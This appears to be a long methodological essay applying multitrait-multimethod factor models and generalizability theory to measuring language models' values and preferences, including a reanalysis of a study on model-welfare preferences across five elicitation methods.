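The main defence of the CT-CU model is that it usually converges to a proper solution when the CT-CM model does not. Marsh and Michael Bailey (1991) fitted both models to 255 matrices built from real data on teenage boys and to 180 simulated ones. The CT-CU model converged to a proper solution for 99% of the real matrices and 96% of the simulated ones, compared with 24% and 22% for the CT-CM model. With small matrices and small samples, the CT-CM model almost always failed.

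Convergence is weak evidence of accuracy, as the invented example shows. But Marsh and Bailey also knew the true values behind their simulated matrices, and the CT-CU estimates were closer to them even when both factor models gave proper solutions. That is stronger evidence for CT-CU, though how far it extends depends on how strongly the methods correlate. The real matrices all came from the same 1,556 boys, with four waves of data collection as the "methods", so they overlapped a good deal and are not 255 independent pieces of evidence.

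Kenny gives an example in which neither model is fully satisfactory. Supervisors, subordinates and the managers themselves rated a group of managers on administration, feedback and consideration. The CT-CM model fitted well, with a chi-square of 9.19 on 12 degrees of freedom, but several trait loadings were weak and one was negative. The CT-CU model gave sensible loadings and also fitted acceptably, with a chi-square of 18.73 on 15 degrees of freedom. However, the difference of 9.54 on 3 degrees of freedom is significant at the 5% level, which gives some reason to think that the methods correlate. A researcher therefore has to choose between the CT-CM model, whose estimates are hard to believe, and the CT-CU model, which assumes that methods are uncorrelated and is probably wrong about that. Marsh would choose the CT-CU model because its estimates are believable.

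### When the CT-CU model is only another way of writing method factors

In Kenny's example, a factor model with uncorrelated method factors also gives a chi-square of 18.73 on 15 degrees of freedom. The fit is the same because, with three traits, the model with correlated uniquenesses has three correlations per method and the model with method factors has three loadings per method. These loadings can usually reproduce the correlations exactly. In the invented example, three method loadings of 0.447 do so, because 0.447² = 0.20.

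The version with method factors has no proper solution when no real loadings can reproduce the covariances among the uniquenesses. Suppose that the three uniquenesses of the forced-choice scores all covary negatively, because choosing one portrait means rejecting another. Each negative covariance requires two loadings with opposite signs, but at least two of any three loadings must share a sign. The CT-CU model can still estimate all three covariances, because it doesn't derive them from loadings. In Marsh's study of 817 students' beliefs about their own abilities, all four factor models with uncorrelated method factors were poorly defined, and all four with correlated uniquenesses were well defined.

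The two versions differ when there are more than three traits. For ten values, each method would have 45 correlations between uniquenesses but only 10 method loadings. Method factors then imply that a single tendency, such as agreeing with portraits, explains everything that scores from one method have in common beyond the values. Comparing the fit of the two versions tests this. In the essay data, one factor could not explain the 15 correlations for each teacher. One factor might also be too few for a rating scale if language models tended both to agree with portraits and to avoid the ends of the scale.

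### Choosing one method as the reference

Eid (2000) instead proposed leaving out one of the method factors, which *Rank Deficiencies in a Latent Variable Model* (2019) lists among the remedies for estimation problems. The method without a factor becomes the reference, and its scores load only on the trait factors. Scores from the other methods also load on their own method factor. The model is called CT-C(M−1) because it has M − 1 method factors for M methods. In the example, it has 28 parameters and 17 degrees of freedom.

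Leaving out a factor changes the meaning of the others. If the rating scale is the reference, the security factor is what the security rating measures apart from error, including any tendency of the language model to agree with portraits. The forced-choice factor then captures what the ratings cannot predict about the forced choices, such as whether a language model picks a portrait more often than its ratings suggest. This definition is clear, but it differs from the "effect of forced choice" in the CT-CM model.

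The simple version does not fit the invented matrix. It predicts a correlation of 0.27 between forced choice and free text for the same value, but the matrix has 0.41. This is the prediction when the parameters match the correlations within methods, those with the rating scale, and those between different values across forced choice and free text. The two methods agree about security in a way that the rating scale does not capture, and a factor that covers all values cannot represent agreement about only one of them.

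Eid and colleagues dealt with this in 2003 by giving every method except the reference a separate factor for each value, which requires several indicators in each cell. In the three-wording example, the cell factors for the same value correlated at 0.54 between two methods, with noise excluded. If the rating scale is the reference, ratings therefore predict 0.54² = 29% of the error-free variance in forced-choice security, and the other 71% is specific to forced choice. The security and benevolence factors would correlate at 0.47, the figure for two values within one method, because both now include any common reaction to rating scales.

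The choice of reference makes no difference to these numbers, because the invented methods are interchangeable. Real ones probably are not. Suppose that, for the same value, the rating scale and forced choice correlate at 0.7 after correction for error, and that each correlates with free-text behaviour at only 0.3. (Song and colleagues found a gap of about this size between questionnaires and reply probabilities, although their correlations ran across values within a language model.) The share of each method's error-free variance that the reference predicts would then be:

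| Method | Rating scale as reference | Free text as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | defines the value | 9% |
| Forced choice | 49% | 9% |
| Free text | 9% | defines the value |

If the rating scale is the reference method, forced choice looks like a decent measure of security and free text looks like a poor one. If free text is the reference, neither of the other methods measures security well. The correlations are the same in both cases, but the definition of security has changed from how a language model describes itself to how it advises people.

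A researcher who wants to know whether questionnaires predict behaviour should probably use behaviour as the reference, because the method factors then show where self-descriptions depart from it. However, the reference method's faults become part of the trait. If the judge who scores the advice mistakes long, hedged answers for concern about safety, the "security" trait will partly measure wordiness, and a good rating scale will look poor because it doesn't predict wordiness. A rating scale is a better reference when the question is about self-description, for example whether a shorter questionnaire could replace a longer one.

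Sometimes no method is a natural reference. In 2008, Eid and colleagues distinguished methods that differ in kind, such as a child's own report and a teacher's, from interchangeable ones, such as reports from several randomly chosen classmates. The CT-C(M−1) model suits methods that differ in kind. Rating scales, forced choices and free text are such methods, but several wordings of one question are closer to interchangeable.

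### Leaving the common part undivided

Experts still disagree about which of these factor models to use. Marsh and colleagues avoid the choice with their extended Campbell-Fiske framework, which requires only an ordinary factor model with one factor per cell. They say the framework rarely has convergence problems for this reason. They recommend at least three indicators per cell and more than 200 respondents.

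The 18,047 students in their demonstration were eighth-graders in Australia, Hong Kong, Slovenia and the United States. School subjects took the place of methods, and the constructs were self-concept (how good students think they are at a subject), intrinsic motivation, extrinsic motivation, achievement and aspiration. The results for Campbell and Fiske's criteria were:

- Measures of the same construct in different subjects correlated at 0.43 on average.
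- This was 0.28 higher than the correlation between different constructs in different subjects.
- It was only 0.04 higher than the correlation between different constructs in the same subject. For mathematics, the difference was zero.
- The pattern of correlations among the constructs was similar in all five subjects, with agreement between 0.83 and 0.99.

The third result is the weakest, as it was in the invented example. Marsh and colleagues point out that it compares the effect of sharing a construct with the effect of sharing a subject. If sharing a construct matters more, even by 0.04, stronger evidence that the constructs are distinct is automatically weaker evidence that the subjects are. They think researchers should take both constructs and subjects seriously unless theory gives a reason to treat one as a nuisance. With language models there often is such a reason, but it isn't always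 obvious. A difference between a model's ratings of itself and its behavior in free text may be the most interesting finding in a study.

The framework also offers a way of reporting the variance that does not hide the ambiguity. Marsh and colleagues use formulas from an older analysis of variance, which need only the average correlations. Applied to the invented matrix and to the students, they give:

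| Component | Formula | Invented matrix | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common to all scores | different trait, different method | 0.158 | 0.15 |
| Specific to the trait | same trait, different method − common | 0.252 | 0.28 |
| Specific to the method (or subject) | different trait, same method − common | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Remainder | 1 − the three above | 0.39 | 0.33 |

The common part has its own line, so nobody has to decide whether it belongs to traits or methods. That decision would matter for the students too, because assigning the common 0.15 to the constructs would give them 43% of the variance and the subjects 24%, while assigning it to the subjects would give the constructs 28% and the subjects 39%.

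The averages conceal a lot of variation. Achievement in one subject correlated between 0.68 and 0.82 with achievement in another, while self-concept in mathematics correlated only 0.13 with self-concept in biology. Marsh and colleagues found a significant interaction between construct and subject, and they argue that the usual factor models cannot detect such an interaction because they add trait and method effects together. This claim is a little too strong, because separate loadings for each score can absorb some of the unevenness. In their data, achievement and aspiration had only one indicator per subject, so the cell factors could not remove measurement error from those scores in the usual way.

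All these approaches treat the methods in a study as the only ones of interest. Marsh noticed in 1989 that this was wrong for his essay data, because the six teachers were a sample from a much larger number of possible raters, and he knew of no solution within factor analysis. Prompt wordings raise the same problem, since a researcher who tries three usually wants to know what would have happened with others.

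## How does generalizability theory divide the same variance?

Cronbach, Gleser and colleagues (1972), in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, built generalizability theory for measurements whose conditions, such as the rater or the test form, represent many others. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, a review of later research, explain that any observed score is one of many that would have served equally well. The ideal would be a person's average over all of those scores, which Cronbach and colleagues call the universe score. Nobody can collect them all, so reliability depends on how accurately a few scores represent the rest.

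Shavelson and Webb illustrate this with Gleser, Green and Winget's study of disaster survivors. Two interviewers each questioned the same 20 adults, and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. The survivors are the object of measurement, because the scores are meant to distinguish them. Interviewers and raters are facets, meaning conditions of measurement that could have been different. The estimated variance components were 1.84 for survivors, 1.82 for survivor × interviewer, 0.27 for survivor × rater and 1.58 for the residual.

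The 1.82 is an interaction: some survivors seemed more anxious to one interviewer and others to the other. This interaction is almost as large as the variance between survivors. The raters mostly agreed about who was more anxious. With two interviewers and two raters, the generalizability coefficient is 0.56, meaning that 56% of the variance in the averaged scores should recur with new interviewers and raters. Adding two raters would raise the coefficient only to 0.61, while adding two interviewers would raise it to 0.70.

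### The equation for one answer

In the invented example, the respondents are language models and the facets are value, method, wording and sample. Values and methods are crossed, because every value occurs with every method. Wordings are nested in methods, because a wording such as listing the rating scale's options in reverse order has no counterpart in free text. Samples are nested in wordings, because the third answer to one prompt doesn't correspond to the third answer to another.

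The variance model for a single answer is a sum:

answer = grand mean + shared effects + language model + language model × value + language model × method + language model × value × method + language model × wording + sample

The shared effects are those of value, method, value × method and wording. They shift every language model's score by the same amount, as when all language models get higher scores on a rating scale than in forced choices. They cannot affect correlations across language models, so the invented matrix contains no trace of them. The other six terms make up the variance of 1 that each standardised score has:

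| Component | What it represents | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Scoring higher than other language models on everything | 0.158 |
| Language model × value | Scoring higher on one value, whatever the method | 0.252 |
| Language model × method | Scoring higher under one method, whatever the value | 0.20 |
| Language model × value × method | A reaction to one value under one method | 0.15 |
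| Wording | A reaction to one wording of one question | 0.12 |
| Sample | Chance differences between answers to the same prompt | 0.12 |

The last three add up to the 0.39 that the CT-CM model left unexplained. Wording and chance now each account for half of the 0.24 that could not be divided using several wordings alone.

The variance model assumes that the effects are uncorrelated, so two answers correlate to the extent that they share components. Two samples from the same prompt differ only in sampling noise and correlate at 0.88. Two wordings of the same question correlate at 0.76, and two methods of measuring the same value correlate at 0.41. A researcher who only repeated her prompts would see the 0.88 and might think her scores were reliable.

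The example also assumes that a reaction to a wording affects only one question. If a reaction to reversed options affected all three values, it would need its own component.

### From averages to components

Researchers traditionally estimate the components by analysis of variance. For each source, they compute a mean square, which measures how much the averages for that source vary. They then set the mean squares equal to their expected values under the variance model and solve for the components.

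Suppose for now that there is one answer for each of the nine combinations of value and method. Each language model has an average over its nine scores. That average contains the whole language model effect, but the value and method interactions partly cancel because there are three of each, and the remainder cancels further because there are nine. The variance of the averages is therefore 0.158 + 0.252/3 + 0.20/3 + 0.39/9 = 0.352. The mean square is nine times this, or 3.168. The others follow in the same way:

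| Source | Expected mean square | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | remainder + 3 × method component + 3 × value component + 9 × language model component | 3.168 |
| Language model × value | remainder + 3 × value component | 1.146 |
| Language model × method | remainder + 3 × method component | 0.99 |
| Remainder | remainder | 0.39 |

Here "value component" and "method component" refer to the interactions of value and method with the language model. The researcher works upwards from the bottom row. The value component is (1.146 − 0.39)/3 = 0.252 and the method component is (0.99 − 0.39)/3 = 0.20. The language model component is (3.168 − 1.146 − 0.99 + 0.39)/9 = 0.158. Brennan's 1992 teaching module, *Generalizability Theory*, gives these formulas for any design with two crossed facets.

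Splitting the remainder requires several answers per combination. With three wordings and two samples of each, every language model gives 54 answers. The expected mean square would be 0.12 for samples, 0.12 + 2 × 0.12 = 0.36 for wordings, and 0.36 + 6 × 0.15 = 1.26 for the three-way interaction, and the same kind of subtraction recovers each component. With only one sample per wording, the effects of wording and chance can't be separated. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI systems, similarly explains that if each language model answers each benchmark question once, nobody can distinguish a model's specific weakness on a question from an unlucky sample.

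Current studies often use restricted maximum likelihood instead. It finds the variance components that would make the data most probable, after allowing for the grand mean and any other fixed effects. This works even if some language models refused some questions or some prompts have more samples than others. In a complete and balanced design, it gives the same estimates as the mean squares unless one of the mean-square estimates would be negative.

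### Why an estimate can be negative

An estimated variance component can be negative, even though a true variance cannot, because it is calculated from differences between mean squares. Shavelson and Webb give two reasons for negative estimates, one of which is sampling error. The estimate for the object of measurement is usually the most important, but it tends to be the least stable because it combines more mean squares than any other, each with its own error. In the example, the language model component is 0.158. With 25 language models, their formula puts its standard error at about 0.11, compared with 0.06 for the remainder, so the estimate for language models would be negative in roughly one sample in twenty.

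The other reason is that the variance model is wrong. In the example, the language model component is also the covariance between two scores that share neither value nor method, and a covariance can be negative. If the values conflicted, with correlations of −0.2 instead of 0.3, and the loadings stayed the same, that covariance would be 0.36 × (−0.2) + 0.25 × 0.2 = −0.022. Adding more language models would not make the estimate positive.

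The centring that Schwartz recommends has a similar effect. If a researcher centres each language model's scores separately under each method, every language model averages zero under every method, so the mean squares for language model and for language model × method are zero. In the example, the estimated components for these two effects would then be −0.084 and −0.13. Because the centring has removed both effects, the researcher should leave them out of the variance model. The estimates for language model × value and for the remainder do not change.

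Cronbach and colleagues suggested replacing a negative variance estimate with zero and using that zero in later calculations. Shavelson and Webb call this reasonable but note that it biases the results and amounts to admitting that the original variance model was wrong. They find Bayesian estimation attractive because it rules out negative variances and gives a range of plausible values for each component. The range is more informative than a zero, but researchers can't use it to detect conflicts between values if the variance model can't represent them.

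### The same numbers as in the factor model

The first four numbers in the example (0.158, 0.252, 0.20 and 0.39) are also what the CT-CM model implies. Its value share, method share and correlations give the first three:

- language model = value share × correlation between values + method share × correlation between methods = 0.36 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.158
- language model × value = value share × (1 − correlation between values) = 0.36 × 0.7 = 0.252
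- language model × method = method share × (1 − correlation between methods) = 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20

This is because each value factor has a part that all three values share and a part of its own. If the values correlate at 0.3, the shared part is 30% of each factor's variance and the separate part is 70%. The method factors divide in the same way, with 20% shared and 80% separate. The two shared parts together make up the common 15.8%, which the CT-CM model has to divide between values and methods, while generalizability theory keeps it as a single component, the language model component.

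When loadings are equal, the data can therefore identify exactly these components. Value shares of 25%, 36% and 41% fitted the invented matrix equally well, and all three give the same four components.

Woehr, Putka and Bowler (2012), in *An examination of G-theory methods for modeling multitrait-multimethod data*, reproduced the components of a generalizability analysis with a heavily restricted confirmatory factor model. *Clarifying the Scope of Generalizability Theory for Multifaceted Assessment*, by Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, lists the restrictions: every loading is 1, the factors are uncorrelated, factors of the same kind have equal variances, and the errors have equal variances. For the invented matrix, the restricted model has one general factor, three value factors and three method factors, with four variances to estimate instead of the CT-CM model's 33 parameters.

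Jackson and colleagues then compared the two approaches on real data from 213 managers in New Zealand. Assessors had rated each manager on seven behaviours in each of three exercises, such as a discussion about selecting new staff. Restricted maximum likelihood and the restricted factor model gave shares of variance that differed by at most 0.02 percentage points, and both gave a generalizability coefficient of 0.90. The two approaches' estimates of how each manager did in each exercise correlated at 0.99.

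For the same data, an ordinary factor model with correlated exercise factors attributed about 40% of the variance to the exercises and 19% to general performance. The variance components were 27.7% for exercise-specific performance and 27.3% for general performance. Jackson and colleagues explain that correlated exercise factors include some of what the exercises have in common. It helps to check for this before comparing a "method share" from a factor analysis with a method component from a generalizability study.

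Jackson and colleagues conclude that there is no good reason to treat generalizability theory as a theory of reliability and factor analysis as a test of validity, as many psychologists do. If the two analyses can produce the same numbers, whether a component concerns reliability or validity should depend on what it represents. The sample component concerns reliability. The language model × value component is evidence that different methods converge, which Campbell and Fiske would have placed at the validity end of their continuum.

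This evidence is limited, however, because the universe score includes everything the methods have in common, whether or not it is a value. A learned habit of sounding caring under every method would count as benevolence. The CT-CM model at least lets the researcher examine how much of the overlap comes from the methods. Generalizability theory instead defines the target as whatever recurs across methods, which makes the estimates more stable but doesn't settle whether they measure values.

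### Keeping the values apart

A single component for language model × value treats all pairs of values alike, although in Schwartz's theory some pairs conflict and others do not. Multivariate generalizability theory can represent these differences by treating the values as a fixed list and estimating separate components for each value and a covariance for each pair. Unlike variances, covariances can be negative. *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, a tutorial by Huebner, Skar and Huang with data and code, shows how to convert the covariances into correlations between universe scores. Measurement error does not weaken these correlations.

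In the invented example, each value has a universe-score variance of 0.41, and any two values have a covariance of 0.158, so their correlation is 0.158/0.41 = 0.385. Within a method, two values have a further covariance of 0.20. The CT-CU model gives the same estimates, and Jackson and colleagues call it the factor-analytic counterpart of the multivariate method. They prefer the simpler version because the CT-CU model has attracted so much criticism.

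The main criticism, that the model attributes to the values what the methods have in common, applies only partly to generalizability theory. A universe score is defined as an average over methods, so 0.41 is the correct universe-score variance. It would be wrong only if the researcher reported it as the variance due to the value alone.

### Unequal loadings or many conditions

The main advantage of a factor model is that loadings can differ between methods. Suppose the method accounts for 45% of the variance in rating-scale scores, 12% in forced-choice scores and 3% in free-text scores. A factor model can show these separate shares, but a variance model gives only their average, 20%. Its projection would then be the same for a study with only rating scales and one with only free text, and wrong for both. Schmitt and Stults consider this the most serious practical limitation of the analysis-of-variance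 approach.

Stanford AIMS Lab reports that unequal loadings are normal in AI benchmarks, where only a few questions still distinguish the strongest systems. The same could easily happen with values. If every language model strongly agrees with one of the benevolence portraits, responses to that portrait don't show which models give benevolence a higher priority.

The main advantage of generalizability theory is that adding conditions does not add parameters. The factor model with three wordings in each of the nine cells had 90 parameters. With ten wordings it would have 216 (90 loadings, 90 error variances and 36 correlations between cell factors). The variance model has the same six components for language models whether there are three wordings or a hundred, and additional wordings make the estimate of the wording component more precise. The variance model also suits wordings better, because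 a researcher usually has no reason to think that paraphrase 4 differs systematically from paraphrase 7.

For classical multitrait-multimethod data, with one score per cell, switching from factor analysis to generalizability theory gains little. *A Multilevel Multitrait-Multimethod Analysis* makes the same point about multilevel models, which also use variance components. On such data, these models are equivalent to a factor model with extra restrictions, but they become more useful with additional information about the traits or persons.

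A researcher could also combine the two families. She could use variance components to find out how many wordings and samples she needs, average over them, and then fit a factor model to the averages to see whether some methods measure a value better than others.

### Projecting other designs

A decision study uses the variance components to estimate how consistent the scores would be with different numbers of methods, wordings or samples. Averaging over several conditions, such as wordings, divides the components that involve them by the number of conditions. The result also depends on the object of measurement, and for language models there are two obvious candidates.

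One is the profile of values, meaning which values a language model favours more than other language models do. Here the signal is language model × value. The language model component and the language model × method component are harmless, because they move all of a language model's values up or down together and leave the shape of the profile unchanged. With k methods, w wordings per method and s samples per wording, the coefficient is:

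profile coefficient = 0.252 / [0.252 + 0.15/k + 0.12/(k × w) + 0.12/(k × w × s)]

The other candidate is a language model's position on a single value, such as security. Now the general tendency to score high is part of what the researcher wants to know, so the signal is 0.158 + 0.252 = 0.41. A reaction to the method is an error, because it could put a language model ahead on security merely because it likes rating scales:

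ranking coefficient = 0.41 / [0.41 + (0.20 + 0.15)/k + 0.12/(k × w) + 0.12/(k × w × s)]

| Methods | Wordings per method | Samples per wording | Answers per value | Profile | Ranking on one value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

With a single answer, the ranking coefficient is 0.41. It must equal the correlation between two methods for the same value, because both describe how well one method's score predicts another's.

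Repeating one prompt ten times helps only a little. Even unlimited samples would raise the profile coefficient to at most 0.48, because averaging over samples does not reduce the effects of wording or method. Ten wordings with one answer each use the same number of answers as ten repetitions but give 0.59, because they average over both wording and sampling noise. With one method, adding more wordings can raise the coefficient to at most 0.63 for profiles and 0.54 for rankings. Three answers from three methods give coefficients above both limits.

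Classical test theory would have predicted a quite different reliability, because its Spearman-Brown formula treats all error as one quantity that shrinks as a test gets longer. Starting from 0.39, the formula gives 0.87 for a test ten times as long. Brennan shows the same problem in an invented study where pupils write essays on several topics and raters score them. Doubling the number of topics raises the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.82, but the classical formula predicts 0.85 because it also shrinks the error from disagreements between raters, which more topics do not reduce.

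The arrangement of the facets also affects the coefficient. In Brennan's example, the 0.74 came from two raters who scored all three of a pupil's essays. If a different pair of raters scores each essay, the number of ratings stays the same but the number of raters rises to six, and the coefficient rises to 0.76. Studies that use language models to judge free text could likewise assign different judges to different questions. The gain is small in Brennan's example because the raters rarely disagreed about the pupils' order, but it could be larger for judges with strong preferences about particular language models.

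The best design can depend on cost. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends comparing designs with the same budget, since another human rating costs much more than another call to a language model. The projections also assume that new conditions resemble the ones already studied. If the wordings studied are ten light paraphrases of the same sentence, the wording component will be small, and the projection will be too optimistic for a colleague who writes the question from scratch.

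The invented scores are standardised across language models, so an ordering that all language models share, such as putting benevolence first, does not count towards the 0.252. Correlations across the ten values within one language model, like those of Song and colleagues, include this shared ordering, so they can be high even if language models hardly differ. They are therefore not comparable with the profile coefficients in the table.

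### Relative and absolute coefficients

All of the coefficients so far are relative. They apply when the researcher compares respondents who faced the same conditions, because the shared effects then cancel. If one wording raises every language model's security score by half a point, the models' order stays the same.

An absolute coefficient applies when the level of the score matters, for instance if a company requires its language model to average at least 4 out of 6 on security. The half point could change that decision, so the shared effects of method and wording count as error. In Brennan's example, the absolute coefficient was 0.68, lower than the relative coefficient of 0.74, because some topics were harder for everyone and some raters were stricter.

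The invented correlations cannot provide an absolute coefficient, because standardising the scores removed the shared effects. Suppose that in the raw data, on the same scale, method and wording shifted all the security scores together with a combined variance of 0.35. The absolute coefficient for one answer would then be 0.41/1.35 = 0.30, while the relative coefficient would be 0.41. An absolute coefficient is also meaningful only if the methods share a unit, and it is hard to say how a rating of 5 compares with choosing the safety portrait 70% of the time.

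Shared effects cancel only if every respondent is measured under the same conditions. Shavelson and Webb note that when each person has a different set of test forms, the difficulty of the forms becomes part of the comparison, and the relative and absolute errors are equal. This happens whenever someone compares two language models using scores from separate publications that used different prompts. In the example, the coefficient for that comparison would be 0.30, even if the only aim was to rank the two models.

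### What changes when methods are fixed

The coefficients above treat methods as a random facet, so the methods in the study represent a larger set of possible ones. A facet is fixed if the researcher would use the same conditions in any repetition and makes no claim about others. If the rating scale is the only method of interest, a language model's reaction to rating scales is part of what the researcher wants to measure. The data stay the same, but as Huebner and colleagues explain, the interaction between the respondent and the fixed facet, divided by the number of conditions, moves from the error variance to the universe-score variance, which is the signal.

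| Design, with one wording and one sample per method | Methods random | Methods fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Profile, one method | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Profile, three methods | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Ranking on one value, one method | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Ranking on one value, three methods | 0.68 | 0.87 |

With the method fixed, only wording is left to generalize over, so the 0.76 is the correlation between two wordings of the same question. It can support a claim about how language models rate portraits, but it would be seriously misleading as evidence about their values more broadly. Brennan warns against fixing a facet merely to get a higher coefficient, because the higher coefficient applies to a narrower question. He also points out that at least one facet has to be random, because otherwise every repetition would be identical and there would be no error by definition.

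Whether a facet should be fixed depends on the claim. Huebner and colleagues discuss 419 texts by Norwegian primary school pupils, which two raters scored on eight scales, such as organisation and spelling. For a claim about writing in the pupils' first-language lessons, those scales might cover everything relevant, so the scale facet could be fixed. Teachers of a second language would probably use other scales, with more on grammar, so a researcher making a claim about writing in general should treat the eight as a sample.

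Schwartz's ten values can reasonably be treated as a fixed facet, because his theory presents them as a complete set. Elicitation methods are harder to classify. Schmitt and Stults doubt that methods are a random sample in most applied studies, and rating scales, forced choices and free text are certainly not a random draw from a known population of methods. But treating them as fixed rules out conclusions about how a language model would act in an untested situation, which is often the reason for measuring its values. The random coefficient suits that purpose better, although it depends on an assumption that the data cannot check. Data from a thousand language models would give precise estimates for these three methods but would not show whether a fourth would behave like them.

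## How much of a measured preference changes with the elicitation method?

The components in the example are invented, so they don't show how much real answers depend on the elicitation method. The closest real data are on what language models prefer for themselves. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight language models about the same 15 outcomes using five elicitation methods, repeated everything five times, and divided the variance using generalizability theory.

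Hung wanted to explain why earlier studies disagree. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that language models have coherent preferences, and that larger models are more coherent. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tested 48 combinations of a language model and a type of outcome. It found coherent preferences in 10.4% of them and no sign of trade-offs in 54.2%. The two studies used different language models, outcomes and methods, so it is unclear which of these caused the disagreement. Hung kept the language models and outcomes the same and changed only the method.

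### Five ways of asking

The outcomes relate to "model welfare", which is how well or badly things go for a language model itself, if that is possible at all. They include shutdown, deletion of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), human oversight, criticism, repetitive work, free time, memory across conversations and the freedom to leave a distressing conversation. The analysis uses these outcomes in place of values.

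| Method | What the language model does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Picks which of two described states of the world it prefers | Utility |
| Numeric ramp | Gives up points in a game, or not, as an outcome gets stronger on a numbered scale | Switching level |
| Verbal ramp | The same, with the strength in words | Switching level |
| Exchange rate | States how much of one outcome is worth a given amount of another | Logarithm of the rate |
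| Self-prediction | Predicts which of two outcomes it is about to choose | Utility |

The forced-choice prompt comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who also explain how to turn choices into utilities. Their Thurstonian model treats the utility of each outcome as normally distributed, with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then Φ[(μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)], where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. If μx exceeds μy by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the language model should choose x 84% of the time. Software fits the means and variances to the observed choices.

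The ramps use a game from *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024). The language model is told to get as many points as possible, and it picks 1, 2 or 3 and gets that many. But picking 3 also brings a penalty, which is pain in the original study and, for example, restricted capabilities in Hung's. The score is the level of the penalty at which the language model stops picking 3. Going by Hung's call counts, each score is based on five answers for the numeric ramp and four for the verbal one, so the scores are coarse.

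In all, 11,400 answers produced 3,000 scores. Utilities, switching levels and log rates have no common unit, so Hung standardised the scores within each combination of language model and method. Every combination then averages zero over its outcomes. As with the centring in the invented example, this forces some components to zero, in this case language model, method, and language model × method. That does no harm when the object of measurement is a profile. However, standardising also gives every combination the same spread, so the noise in a nearly indifferent language model's scores becomes as large as another model's firm preferences.

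### What the components add up to

| Component | What it represents | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | An order of outcomes common to all language models and methods | 0.1883 | 17.9% |
| Language model × outcome | Preferences specific to a language model, whatever the method | 0.0279 | 2.7% |
| Method × outcome | Changes of order with the method, the same for all language models | 0.3124 | 29.7% |
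| Language model × method × outcome | Changes with the method that differ between language models | 0.1963 | 18.6% |
| Residual | Differences between repetitions | 0.3279 | 31.1% |

Hung's main result is that 87.6% of language-model-specific preference changes with the elicitation method. The calculation, 0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279) = 0.876, leaves out the residual and everything the language models have in common.

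The generalizability coefficient for a profile has the same form as in the invented example. With five methods and five repetitions, it is 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.348. With one method and one repetition, it is 0.051, compared with 0.39 in the invented example. Increasing the repetitions from five to ten would raise the coefficient only from 0.348 to 0.378, while increasing the methods from five to ten would raise it to 0.516. Reaching 0.80, which Hung gives as the usual standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 methods with five repetitions each.

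The 0.348 is a profile coefficient, so it leaves out the order of the 15 outcomes that all the language models share. Hung's description of it as applying to the ranking a language model gives the outcomes is therefore not quite right. Whether a particular language model minds shutdown more than criticism depends on its whole order, including the shared part. For that question, the shared order counts as signal and the shared changes with the method count as error. The signal is 0.1883 + 0.0279 = 0.2162, the error is (0.3124 + 0.1963)/5 + 0.3279/25 = 0.115, and the coefficient is 0.65. With one method and one repetition, the coefficient is 0.21. The share that changes with the method is 70% instead of 88%, so a single method is still a poor guide, but the problem is less extreme than the main result suggests.

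The coefficient of 0.348 is also imprecise. Given Hung's degrees of freedom, the estimate of 0.0279 has a standard error of about 0.016. If the effects are normally distributed, a 95% interval for the coefficient runs from about 0.04 to 0.58, and the number of methods needed to reach 0.80 could be from about 15 to several hundred.

### Could the scoring have produced the result?

The five methods differ in precision, which could make them seem to disagree even if they measured the same preferences. Hung therefore simulated 200 studies of the same size in which each language model had a single profile that determined its answers under all five methods. The share that changed with the method averaged 0.278, with a 95th percentile of 0.365 and a maximum of 0.442. The share in the real data was 0.876, far above all of these, so imprecise scoring is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The comparison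 depends on how much the simulated language models differ from one another, because larger differences lower the share.

Hung also repeated the calculation with parts of the data removed. Leaving out one method at a time gave values between 0.813 and 0.934, and leaving out one language model at a time gave 0.784 to 0.925. The lowest value, 0.777, came from removing four outcomes for which the verbal ramp varied something other than intensity, such as probability or delay. No single method or language model is responsible for the 0.876, though these calculations share most of their data and so aren't independent confirmations.

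### The language models that dropped out

All these figures come from five of the eight language models. Hung's analysis of variance needed a complete table, so he dropped three models, and with them 37.5% of the data, although only 158 of the 3,000 scores were missing.

Hermes 3, a retrained version of Llama, gave usable answers to only 37.1% of the questions. Most of the rest were malformed, and about a third of its answers hit the length limit. Claude Opus 4.8 gave usable answers to 63.3%, refused 18.4%, and answered zero to every exchange-rate question that Hung could score, which left no profile to analyse. Llama 3.1 was missing only about five of its 375 scores, so restricted maximum likelihood, which tolerates missing scores, could have kept it in the analysis. The share of usable answers also varied by method, from 71.9% on the exchange-rate questions to 92.3% on the verbal ramp.

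The analysis includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, although it answered "zero" to 96% of the exchange-rate questions. After standardisation, its exchange-rate profile depends entirely on the few other answers. This probably adds to the apparent disagreement between methods, though the result holds without Gemini and without the exchange-rate questions.

A more serious problem is that the five remaining language models have similar preferences. Their profiles, averaged over methods, correlate between 0.62 and 0.95. Any method can look unreliable when respondents differ this little, just as an arithmetic test does in a class where everyone is equally good at arithmetic. The same five methods might be more reliable with a more varied group. Claude's profile correlates only 0.13 to 0.54 with the other five, so excluding it may have removed real differences, although its missing answers make that hard to judge.

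### Are these really five different methods?

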